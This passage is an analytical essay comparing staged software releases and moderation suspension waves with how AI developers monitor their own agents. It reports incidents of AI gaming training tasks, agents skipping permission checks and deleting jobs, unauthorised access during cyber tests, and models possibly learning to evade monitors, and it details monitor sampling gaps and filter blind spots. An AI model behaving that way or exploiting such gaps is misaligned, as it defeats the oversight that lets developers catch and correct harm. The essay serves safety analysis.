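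Several checks had missed the fault. All 12 automated test cases used a wildcard in the 21st position, and the program that validated new rules assumed that the sensor would supply 21 values. Four earlier rules of the same type had worked in real use, and CrowdStrike cited them as one reason for trusting the July release. But four successes are compatible with a failure rate of about 50%, and none of those rules had used the faulty field.

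A trial on 1% of the affected computers would have crashed about 85,000 of them instead of 8.5 million, if CrowdStrike had noticed the crashes before widening the release. The company now tests each new rule on a small group of computers, then releases it to successively larger "rings", waiting at each one to collect data. The problems this should catch include sudden increases in false positives as well as crashes. CrowdStrike's *One Year Later* (2025) adds that customers can now stay on a particular version of the rules, and that the sensor can detect repeated crashes and switch to a safe mode automatically.

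### Cloudflare's outages of November and December 2025

Cloudflare carries traffic between websites and their visitors and filters out attacks. One of its machine-learning models scores how likely each request is to come from a bot. The model depends on a file listing the traits it should use. Cloudflare sent a new version to its whole network every few minutes to keep up with attackers.

On 18 November 2025 a change to database permissions filled the file with duplicate entries. *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* (Cloudflare, 2025) describes two results. Servers with the company's newer software hit a limit of 200 traits and returned error pages. Servers with the older software kept running but gave every request a score of zero, so customers who blocked bots would have blocked many real visitors. This second failure is the closest to a wave of wrongful suspensions, because the monitor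 kept producing scores but the scores were wrong.

The database change was itself being rolled out gradually, which made the fault harder to diagnose. Only the updated part of the database produced bad files, so the network failed, recovered and failed again as good and bad files went out. Engineers at first suspected an attack, and they took about three hours to get most traffic flowing normally. Releasing a change to one part of a system in stages is less useful if the next part immediately sends its output everywhere.

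The second outage began on 5 December, while Cloudflare was trying to protect customers from a newly disclosed flaw in React, a widely used tool for building websites. *Cloudflare outage on December 5, 2025* (Cloudflare, 2025) explains that engineers were gradually increasing how much of each request the company's firewall inspected. An internal tool for testing new firewall rules could not handle the larger size, so the engineers turned it off through a system that reaches every server within seconds. Turning it off triggered an old bug, and about 28% of the company's web traffic failed for around 25 minutes.

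The tool ran new rules internally before customers got them, much like shadow mode. The switch was a "killswitch" for quickly disabling a faulty rule. Two safety features therefore helped cause the outage. Cloudflare had used the killswitch many times, but never on a rule of that type. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025) strongly supports killswitches but notes that every reliability feature adds complexity, which can create new ways to fail.

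According to Cloudflare's *Updating the WAF maximum payload values* (2025), a firewall change that the company was releasing gradually caused a surge in false positives by inspecting more of each request. Cloudflare reversed the change for paying customers, but free customers saw no increase and kept the new inspection limit. Cloudflare normally releases software to free customers before paying ones, so the first customer stage would have shown no problem. Starting with the least important customers limits the damage from a crash, but those customers may not resemble the rest closely enough to reveal a problem with accuracy.

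Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) set out a plan to release configuration changes as carefully as it releases software, with measures of success at each stage and automatic reversal if a stage fails. By May 2026 Cloudflare had finished the work that it says would have prevented both outages. If its servers receive a file they can't read, they now keep using the last good version where possible. A moderation system could likewise return to the old rule when a new one fails.

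These methods would be harder to apply to suspensions. Server errors show up on a chart within minutes, but a wrongful suspension looks like a correct one until someone examines the case. Automatic checks can therefore detect an unusual number of suspensions, but not an unusual number of mistakes.

### What Meta and Pinterest have disclosed

Meta says it requires new AI systems to outperform existing ones, tests each model in several phases, holds it to accuracy benchmarks and monitors it for unexpected changes after release. Its description does not mention an initial release to a random share of accounts, a comparison group or a procedure for undoing past suspensions, though Meta may have all three.

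Pinterest has not said how it released the expanded enforcement that, as Social Media Today reported, it blamed for its mistaken suspensions.

Pinterest's transparency reports include a note about the error that covers both of the first two quarters of 2025, so the fault may have begun before users started complaining in late April. Users complained about the label "adult content", but account deactivations under that policy fell from 108,140 in the first quarter to 30,929 in the second, while deactivations for child safety, a much more serious accusation, rose. Pinterest also removed 659,426 distinct images under the child safety policy in the second quarter, up from 12,083 in the first, while the number of Pins removed only doubled. One wrong entry in a match database would have multiplied the Pins removed but barely changed the number of distinct images. Overly loose match settings would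 fit the figures better, but some of the extra removals may have been correct.

Neither company has published a post-mortem comparable to CrowdStrike's or Cloudflare's for a suspension wave, and Meta hasn't explained its late-2025 bug, so outsiders can't show that either company skipped staging. The bug was brief, which could mean that Meta's checks caught a faulty change early, or that the change reached everyone and someone quickly switched it off.

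### Undoing suspensions

A rollback means withdrawing a change and undoing the actions it caused. Withdrawing the change is usually easier. CrowdStrike stopped sending its faulty file in 78 minutes, but that did not fix the computers that had already crashed, and it took until 29 July for about 99% of sensors to be online again. Withdrawing a faulty moderation rule likewise does not reinstate the accounts it suspended.

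To reverse the suspensions in bulk, a platform needs a log of which version of a rule caused each one. If version 14 of a classifier turns out to be faulty, engineers can list every account it suspended, set aside those with separate violations and restore the rest. Meta presumably had something like this list after its age verification fault.

The log should also record the policy wording in force at the time. In June 2025 Pinterest removed its exceptions for nudity in art, science and breastfeeding content, at first only in the American English version of its guidelines (Schneider, 2025, *Pinterest bans all nudity in the US*). Without a record of the old wording, a reviewer might uphold the removal of a painting that the rules allowed when the platform took it down.

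When a platform restores a wrongly suspended account, it may also have to cancel strikes, restore linked accounts and remove the mistaken decisions from the data it uses to train future classifiers. If it leaves a wrong entry in a match database, the monitor could suspend the same people again the next day.

Deleted data makes recovery much slower. *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* (Tuber and Trumic, 2026) describes a clean-up program that was supposed to remove customers' internet address ranges on request. A bug made it treat every range as one to remove. Because it worked through them gradually, an engineer was able to stop it after it had withdrawn about 1,100 of the 4,306 ranges. Cloudflare restored around 800 within two and a half hours of the start. The remaining 300 or so took about five hours because the program had also deleted the settings that linked them to Cloudflare's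 services.

A platform should therefore hide a suspended account's posts, messages and follower lists, but not delete them until the time for appeals and audits has passed. It could also adopt the circuit breaker that Cloudflare planned after the February outage, which stops a process that is making too many changes too quickly. For suspensions, this could be a daily limit on how many accounts a new rule can suspend without a person's approval.

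A rollback cannot reverse some consequences. Pinterest reported about 203,000 Pins to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children in the second quarter of 2025, up from about 23,000 in the first, and attributed the increase partly to its internal error. It can send corrections, but it cannot undo an investigation that has already begun. A new rule that can trigger such reports should probably stay in shadow mode longer.

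### When a platform needs to act quickly

Staging also lets violators outside the trial keep their accounts for longer. As an invented example, suppose a rule would catch 500 violators a day, and the platform limits it to 1% of accounts for two days. About 990 violators will get up to two extra days. But if the rule is faulty and would wrongly suspend 20,000 people a day at full scale, the trial limits wrongful suspensions to 400 instead of 40,000. If one new rule in 20 is that bad, staging prevents an average of 1,980 wrongful suspensions for each rule released.

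That is a good tradeoff for spam, but it might be a terrible one if the 990 violators are abusing children. Pinterest says its policy is to err on the side of deactivation when child safety may be at stake and to handle mistakes on appeal. Attackers' ability to adapt is another reason to release a rule quickly. A spammer who loses ten of 1,000 accounts in a 1% trial has been warned and can use the other 990 to experiment.

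A platform can often act quickly without suspending anyone. It could immediately hide suspicious files or pause uploads on every account, while introducing suspensions in stages. When the danger comes from the content, this would protect potential victims almost as well as immediate suspensions. It would protect them less well when an adult is sending private messages to a child, but the platform could pause the messages too.

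Stages can be short. Cloudflare's automated alerts led it to declare an incident three minutes after the December change began to spread, so a ten-minute pause at 1% of servers might have prevented most of the outage. By May 2026, it was releasing changes to one of its main systems more than 50 times a week, each in waves. Auditing suspensions takes longer than checking for crashes, but reviewers can examine a few hundred cases within hours if the platform makes the audit a priority.

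Cloudflare concluded that the ability to change its whole network almost instantly is useful in many cases but "rarely necessary". In the December outage, the React flaw was urgent, but switching off the testing tool was not, since Cloudflare said the tool had no effect on customer traffic. Engineers sent this routine change through the fast route because that was how the system worked. A platform that keeps a fast route for emergencies could require a named person to approve each use, and could make any rule released that way expire after a day or two unless reviewers have audited its suspensions.

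## What carries over to AI systems that monitor other AI systems

AI developers now monitor their own agents much as platforms monitor their users. An agent is a model that carries out a task by itself, for example by writing a program, running it and acting on the result. An agent with access to a company's computers could delete files, leak data or ruin other people's work, so OpenAI and Anthropic have other models read records of what their agents did and flag anything suspicious. People then review some of the flags. Most of this monitoring is offline, meaning it happens after the agent has acted.

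### What OpenAI and Anthropic monitor

In its first five months, OpenAI's monitor covered tens of millions of trajectories from internal coding agents, according to SecurityBrief New Zealand. A trajectory is the record of everything an agent did during one task. About 1,000 conversations, fewer than one in 10,000, triggered alerts of moderate severity, or about seven a day. Many of these alerts came from OpenAI's own deliberate tests. OpenAI's safety oversight and security incident teams reviewed the conversations. No conversation triggered the highest level of alert, which OpenAI reserves for behaviour such as coherent scheming.

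The monitor also flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported, but employees can report only what they notice, so the comparison leaves out anything that both they and the monitor missed. Some traffic also isn't monitored at all. According to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026), METR, a research group that evaluates AI models and developers' safety measures, estimated that 75% to 94% of OpenAI's internal agent traffic from its stronger models was eligible for monitoring.

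Anthropic published a detailed account of its own monitoring in April 2026, and its August *Risk Report* (2026) has an appendix on the same subject. The shares below come from a security blogger's reading of the report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

| Internal traffic | What the monitor reads | Share checked |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs with written reasoning, from the most common agent software | The output | All |
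| Other outputs with written reasoning and signs of tool use | The output | 5% |
| Actions with real effects, from the most common coding agents | The instructions and the output | 25% |
| Other internal traffic with signs of tool use | The instructions and the output | 0.2% |
| Everything else | The instructions and the output | 0.02% |

Whether a small sample is enough depends on how often an agent misbehaves. A monitor that checks a random 25% of actions has a 94% chance of checking at least one of ten harmful actions (1 − 0.75¹⁰), but only a 25% chance if there is just one. If it checks 0.2% of actions, it has an 82% chance of skipping all of an agent's 100 harmful actions. At the end of August, Anthropic said it had extended its offline monitoring to most other internal use of agents based on its most advanced models, so some of these shares are probably out of date.

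Anthropic is unusually open about its monitors' error rates. It first used a monitor that gave an immediate verdict on an agent's instructions and output, then switched to one that reasons in writing before deciding.

| Material | Flagged by the first monitor | Flagged by the monitor that reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic records of dangerous or scheming behaviour | 92% | 100% |
| Real records that Anthropic chose for recklessness or security risk | 6 of 7 | 5 of 7 |
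| Ordinary internal traffic | 0.3% | 1% |

The second monitor did better on the synthetic records but flagged more than three times as much ordinary traffic, and nearly all of those flags were presumably false alarms. Seven real records are too few to show which monitor is better at catching real incidents. A separate monitor, which reads only the agent's output, caught 72% of synthetic examples of misaligned reasoning and flagged 1.2% of ordinary traffic.

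Before anyone reads these flags, a second automated stage removes common types of false alarm and summarises the rest. For the monitor in the table, this stage discards 95% of the flags. Anthropic's researchers then read about 50 trajectories a week in total. To test the second stage, Anthropic put five trajectories from an internal exercise into a day of ordinary traffic, and four of them reached the researchers. With only five cases, the true share of such trajectories that reach the researchers could be from about 28% to over 99%.

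### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

In August 2026 Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings as low, up from very low in February. Misalignment here means a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that rating for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models still had limited capabilities, rather than because of its safeguards or alignment training. They called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

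METR's reviewers also thought the monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, after seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version of its report. Anthropic left out descriptions of specific weaknesses in its monitoring too, so that future models would not find them in search results or training data. That is a reasonable precaution, but it means outsiders have to take Anthropic's and METR's word for how serious the gaps are.

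Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part. It redacted nothing, and METR made only minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments. The arrangement could have made the reviewers more cautious, but their conclusions are unflattering. METR also had some first-hand knowledge of Anthropic's monitoring, because a staff member had spent three weeks testing it earlier in the year. That testing found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has since fixed.

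If the risk is low mainly because the models are limited, it could rise as they improve even if the monitoring gets no worse.

### Monitors that share the agent's mistakes

Anthropic uses versions of Claude to monitor agents that also run on Claude. Kim and colleagues found that models from the same developer tend to make the same mistakes, so a monitor may accept an agent's bad action because it would have done the same thing itself. This risk adds to the worry on platforms that a second check would repeat the monitor's mistake.

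*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes one of Anthropic's newer methods, in which Claude assesses its own conversations with users for signs of misuse. After each response, the software adds a short instruction to reflect on the conversation's safety. Claude then states whether it refused, whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm is involved and how urgently a person should look at it, and gives a one-sentence explanation. This takes little extra compute because the model has already processed the conversation.

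With a false-positive rate of 1%, self-assessment on Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones. These figures measure agreement with the stronger classifier, which can also be wrong, so they may differ from the share of all harmful conversations that self-assessment catches. For example, if there were 100 harmful conversations and the stronger classifier flagged 80, self-assessment would flag about 62 of those 80, but the comparison would not show how many of the other 20 it caught. It might catch most of them if the two methods miss different conversations, but if it misses everything the stronger classifier misses, its real detection rate would be about 62%.

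There is some evidence that the blind spots differ. Zhang and colleagues report that since June self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had missed. They present it as an additional layer of defence, which is much safer than relying on it alone. But a model that helps with something harmful because it misunderstands the request will probably misunderstand it again when it assesses the conversation.

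The lesson about shared errors therefore carries over well, and it may matter more for agents than for accounts. Innocent people flagged by a monitor will at least complain, but if an agent and its monitor both misclassify a harmful action as harmless, there may be nothing to alert anyone.

### How false alarms lead to missed harm

The limit on how much people can review also carries over. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company's agents take 2,000,000 actions a day and the monitor wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. At ten minutes each, reading the roughly 2,000 false alerts would take about 333 hours a day, or 42 reviewers working eight hours each. Anthropic's monitor flagged 1% of ordinary traffic, and at that rate the company would need more than 400 reviewers.

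Now suppose ten of the day's actions are harmful and the monitor flags nine. The reviewers have about 2,009 alerts, of which fewer than one in 200 is real. If the company has ten reviewers, they can carefully read 480 alerts a day. The table compares ways to deal with the rest. It assumes that reviewers always recognise a harmful action when they have ten minutes, but only half the time when they hurry. It also assumes that a higher threshold would cut the alerts to 480 and flag six of the ten harmful actions. The filter in the last row performs as well as Anthropic's second stage did in its small test.

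| Response | Alerts read | Minutes for each | Harmful actions recognised, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hire 32 more reviewers | 2,009 | 10 | 9 |
| Read a random selection | 480 | 10 | About 2 |
| Read everything quickly | 2,009 | 2.4 | 4 or 5 |
| Raise the threshold | 480 | 10 | 6 |
| Add a second AI filter | About 107 | 10 | About 7 |

Adding the extra filter is by far the cheapest way to recognise most of the harmful actions, because three reviewers could handle the actions it passes on. This explains why developers use such a filter, but the figure of seven depends on a test with only five trajectories. If the filter passed on only 28% of the harmful actions, reviewers would see two or three of the ten.

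In all but the first case, false alarms make the company miss harm that its monitor had detected or could have detected. This is the main reason the suspension waves are relevant to AI agents, even though the platforms mostly had trouble with false positives and AI developers mostly fear false negatives. When a monitor produces too many false alarms, its operators are under pressure to raise the threshold, filter the alerts or read them less carefully, and each of these can let real harm through.

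The evidence for this link is stronger for thresholds than for careless reading. When Meta loosened its enforcement in 2025 to reduce mistakes, violent content on Facebook became more common, and Meta attributed part of the rise to the change. In a smaller example, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview twice deleted large numbers of jobs from a computing cluster by mistake. Anthropic's first stage flagged both incidents, but the second stage, which filters the flags, did not bring either to the researchers' attention, probably because Anthropic had designed it to concentrate on more dangerous behaviour. Anthropic says it would have liked to see both incidents.

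The closest evidence on careless reading of monitors' flags comes from AI training. Developers train models on large numbers of practice tasks, called environments, that score the model's work automatically. If an environment is faulty, the model can learn to cheat. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), automated monitors flagged faulty environments and people decided what to do about them. By spring 2026, the company was producing environments faster than it could vet them, and problems were accumulating faster than it could fix them. Reviewers sometimes dismissed correct flags as false positives, so faulty environments stayed in training too long.

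This fits the argument but doesn't prove it. Anthropic does not blame the dismissals on the reviewers' workload. It is responding partly by tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag, which suggests they had been too loose. The reviewers might have made the same mistakes with half as many cases.

Platform reviewers may trust flags too readily because most of them are right. If more than 99% of alerts about agents are false, reviewers are instead tempted to dismiss alerts too readily. In the example, someone who dismissed every alert without reading it would be right 99.6% of the time.

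Even when a company reviews old records all at once, people can't read all the flags. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search that year for cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. The first scan covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents, but it missed a set of transcripts in which Claude also had internet access. That set contained a fourth incident, from January, which Anthropic found only in August while assembling transcripts to share with METR. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts, and a simple first stage flagged 9.2 million of them. At ten minutes per transcript, reviewing those would have taken about 770 people a year, so Claude reviewed them instead. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

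### Changes that make a monitor miss more

When a faulty rule suspends too many people, they soon complain, but a change that makes an AI monitor miss more problems produces fewer alerts, which could easily look like good news. Anthropic reported in April that it regularly changed the exact filters in its second stage without measuring whether the new filters discarded more real problems. Each change might have been an improvement, but nobody could have known that from the number of alerts alone.

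The worst known example of such a silent failure involved people's conversations with a model, not an agent's actions. Anthropic uses classifiers to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that, from May 2025 until April 2026, these classifiers did not run on the conversations of contractors who gave feedback on its models. There were about 50,000 of these contractors, and only the contracting companies had vetted them. The setting that disabled the classifiers also disabled the log of what they would have flagged, so reviewers got no flags and no sign that any were missing.

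Anthropic later had a Claude model search the transcripts it had kept. The model flagged 62 that did not come from deliberate testing, and Anthropic found no evidence of concerning misuse in them. Serious harm is therefore unlikely, but the failure is no less worrying. The 133 million exchanges averaged about 400,000 a day. If someone had sent one obviously forbidden test request through the contractors' system each day, Anthropic could have found the problem on the first day instead of after eleven months.

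Discord could also have found its bug with a simple check, but at least it had users who complained. Contractors had no reason to complain that a classifier failed to block them, and most of them probably never noticed.

Staged releases would help less here than they did on the platforms. If a company tries a new filter on 1% of traffic, it may wait months for a real incident to occur in that 1%, and it might not notice if the filter discards that incident. The stages are useful only if the company also has some way to measure how often the filter misses real incidents.

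When checks fall behind, a company can also stop making changes. In April 2026 Anthropic froze its training environments for about a month while it rebuilt the system that ran them. It flagged problems in more than 10% of the environments then in use and returned them to use only after fixing them. A month without changes sets back a company competing with other developers, which may be one reason Anthropic had not done this earlier.

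### Reversing an action instead of restoring an account

Stopping an agent usually does much less harm than suspending a person's account. The agent has no followers, income or family photos to lose, and the company can start it again. Anthropic uses a classifier in its internal cybersecurity tests. If a model aggressively probes or tries to escape its test environment, or unexpectedly gets internet access, the classifier blocks the action before it takes effect, ends the task and alerts a person. A platform that suspended people this readily would anger thousands of users, but a developer that stops a task by mistake mostly loses some computing time.

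This advantage is smaller when the task is long or other people are waiting for the result. Anthropic's staff often give Mythos Preview work that takes hours or a whole day. If a monitor wrongly stops 0.1% of actions and its errors are independent, it will interrupt about 63% of 1,000-action tasks at least once. Employees would soon look for agents that ran without the monitor. The false-positive rate therefore matters even though each mistake does little harm.

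A monitor that works offline can't prevent damage, so the company has to reverse it afterwards, which is often possible. In February 2026 Anthropic noticed that Mythos Preview had started cheating on its training tasks and writing notes to an imaginary reviewer. The company discarded three days of training and resumed from an earlier copy. This was much like rolling back a moderation rule, but simpler, because no user had lost an account in the meantime.

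Reversing mistakes depends on having records, with AI agents as well as accounts. In another incident described in the August report, an Anthropic employee whose AI use was neither logged nor monitored gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Because of outdated instructions, the agent started other agents that skipped the usual permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Staff learned of the deletion from the missing jobs, not from a monitor. Anthropic believes that the agent was trying to delete only its own jobs, but cannot confirm this without a record.

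Fast detection also has limited value if the decision that follows is slow. *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* (Rein, 2026) links to an OpenAI case in which a monitor flagged an agent within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. The company did not stop the agent until two and a half hours after that. The reviewer may have had good reasons to let it run, such as to see what it would do, but an automatic pause would have given them time to decide without adding to the risk.

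### Where agents differ from account holders

An agent does not appeal when a monitor stops it. The employee who assigned the task may complain, but probably only if the work is important to them. A developer therefore gets less information about false alarms than a platform does, and it can't use a sudden rise in appeals as a warning. However, the developer usually has the whole record of what the agent did, including its written reasoning, and can examine it without asking anyone's permission. Reviewers of a suspended account often have much less information.

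Copies of an agent also resemble one another far more than users do. If one copy of a model deletes other people's jobs, another copy with similar instructions might do the same, whereas one user sharing illegal images is no evidence against most other users. As soon as a developer confirms one case, it can therefore search its logs for the same behaviour, which Anthropic says it would do when appropriate. A platform that penalised accounts for resembling a guilty one would be making the mistake that apparently led to Enderman losing his channels.

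Because copies of an agent behave alike, a monitor that misreads a harmless habit, such as clearing out temporary files, may flag thousands of them at once. Reviewers could examine a sample and clear the whole group, as they could with appeals about a single faulty rule. This is riskier with agents, because one of the thousands of deletions might have removed somebody else's work, and reviewers would clear it along with the false alarms.

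A monitored model might also try to avoid detection. Spammers do this too, but they have to learn how a platform's monitor works by trial and error. A model could learn it during training, if training rewards whatever the monitor misses. Anthropic modified the classifier it uses in training to avoid encouraging this. Rein considers current models relatively bad at hiding their misbehaviour from human reviewers, since recent incidents left plenty of evidence in logs and written reasoning. He argues that developers should still protect the systems that record and display this evidence as they would any critical security system.

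This difference weakens the comparison more than the others do. No platform has published anything about how many violators its monitor misses, and a detection rate measured on ordinary test cases could be far higher than the rate for a model that is trying to hide. The suspension waves are evidence about monitors that fail by accident, so they are a poor guide to how a monitor would fail against a capable opponent.

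The two settings also differ in which mistake is worse. A false alarm about an agent may take ten minutes of a reviewer's time, while a missed action could be a serious security breach, so it makes sense to set the threshold for an alert much lower than the threshold for a suspension. This works only while people can still read the alerts. That limit makes the two settings more alike than the difference in stakes suggests.

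### When an AI developer bans its own users

AI developers also ban people who misuse their models, for example to break into computers. These bans fall between platform suspensions and the monitoring of AI agents. As with a platform suspension, a person loses an account and may want to appeal. But the evidence is a conversation with a model, and the same model or another one may have flagged it.

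Self-assessment shows why a flag alone is a poor reason for a ban. Suppose that one in 1,000 of a million conversations is harmful (the base rate is invented). At the rates that Zhang and colleagues report, and treating the stronger classifier as always correct, self-assessment would flag 780 of the 1,000 harmful conversations and about 10,000 harmless ones, so only about 7% of its flags would be correct. An innocent person who had 500 conversations could expect around five flags, so a rule that banned people after three would mostly ban heavy users. The priority score for human review suggests that Anthropic uses self-assessment to choose which conversations people should review, which is a much better use of it.

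The errors would also affect some users more than others. A security researcher, a novelist writing about terrorism and a toxicologist might each ask questions all day that resemble misuse. Three flags on such a user are not independent evidence, just as three strikes are not independent evidence against an artist whose style a classifier misclassifies. A reviewer can see this by reading the whole account history, but may confirm the same mistake three times if they judge each flagged conversation separately.

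Appeals should work better here than on most platforms. The developer often has the conversation and the monitor's one-sentence explanation, so it could tell users exactly what they were accused of. It might hesitate, because a detailed explanation would also help people who are misusing the model. Any published counts of bans, appeals and reversals would be as hard to interpret as a platform's overturn rate.

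### Design choices and what they cost

A developer could use a monitor that doesn't share the agent's origin, such as another company's model. Suppose that two monitors each miss 10% of harmful actions and wrongly flag 0.1% of harmless ones, and that the developer reviews anything either of them flags. If their errors are independent, together they miss only 1% of harmful actions. If their errors have a correlation of 0.6, they miss 6.4%. False alerts in the earlier example would rise from 2,000 to about 4,000 with independent errors, or 2,800 with correlated ones. The developer would therefore need between 17 and 42 more reviewers. It would also have to let another company's model read its internal work, or use an open-weight model that might be less capable. If that model is much weaker, it may add more false alarms than detections.

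Making the first response reversible is probably the easiest choice to justify. A monitor could pause a suspicious agent and save its state, leaving a person to decide whether to end the task. Pausing leaves computers idle and delays work. For actions that nobody can undo, such as sending data to an outsider, the pause has to come before the action, so the company needs a real-time monitor and has to accept slower agents.

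A company should also decide in advance what happens when there are more alerts than people can read. Otherwise, the agents will keep working while the backlog grows, which is the most convenient outcome but also the most dangerous. The company could instead require agents with access to sensitive systems to pause whenever an urgent alert has waited for more than an hour, while agents doing harmless work carry on. This rule would cause the most disruption when the company is busiest. It would also give employees a reason to classify their own agents as harmless, and a faulty monitor could halt much of the company's work. But the pauses would disrupt work enough for managers to notice the overload, which a backlog alone would not.

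Changes to an offline monitor are easy to test in shadow mode. For a week before replacing a filter, a developer can run the old and new versions side by side and have people read the cases on which they disagree, particularly those that only the old one kept. This takes twice the computing for that week and won't reveal cases that both versions discard.

To find those, the company has to plant test cases. If staff put 60 harmful trajectories into ordinary traffic and reviewers recognise all of them, the share the system misses is probably below 5%, by the same 3/n rule as for a clean audit. Reading them takes ten hours at ten minutes each. The cases should enter at the start of the monitoring process and count as caught only when a person responds, since testing the classifier alone would not have revealed that it was switched off for the contractors. The planted cases also make the work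 less monotonous, because reviewers have a reason to read the day's alerts if they know that a few are certainly real.

Planted cases have drawbacks too. Reviewers may learn to recognise them, and the cases may be easier to detect than real misbehaviour, especially if the same developer's models wrote them. A company would have to renew them regularly and base some on real incidents. It could plant similar cases on quiet days and busy ones. If reviewers caught fewer on busy days, the company would have direct evidence that false alarms lead to missed harm, and it could work out how many alerts its reviewers can handle.
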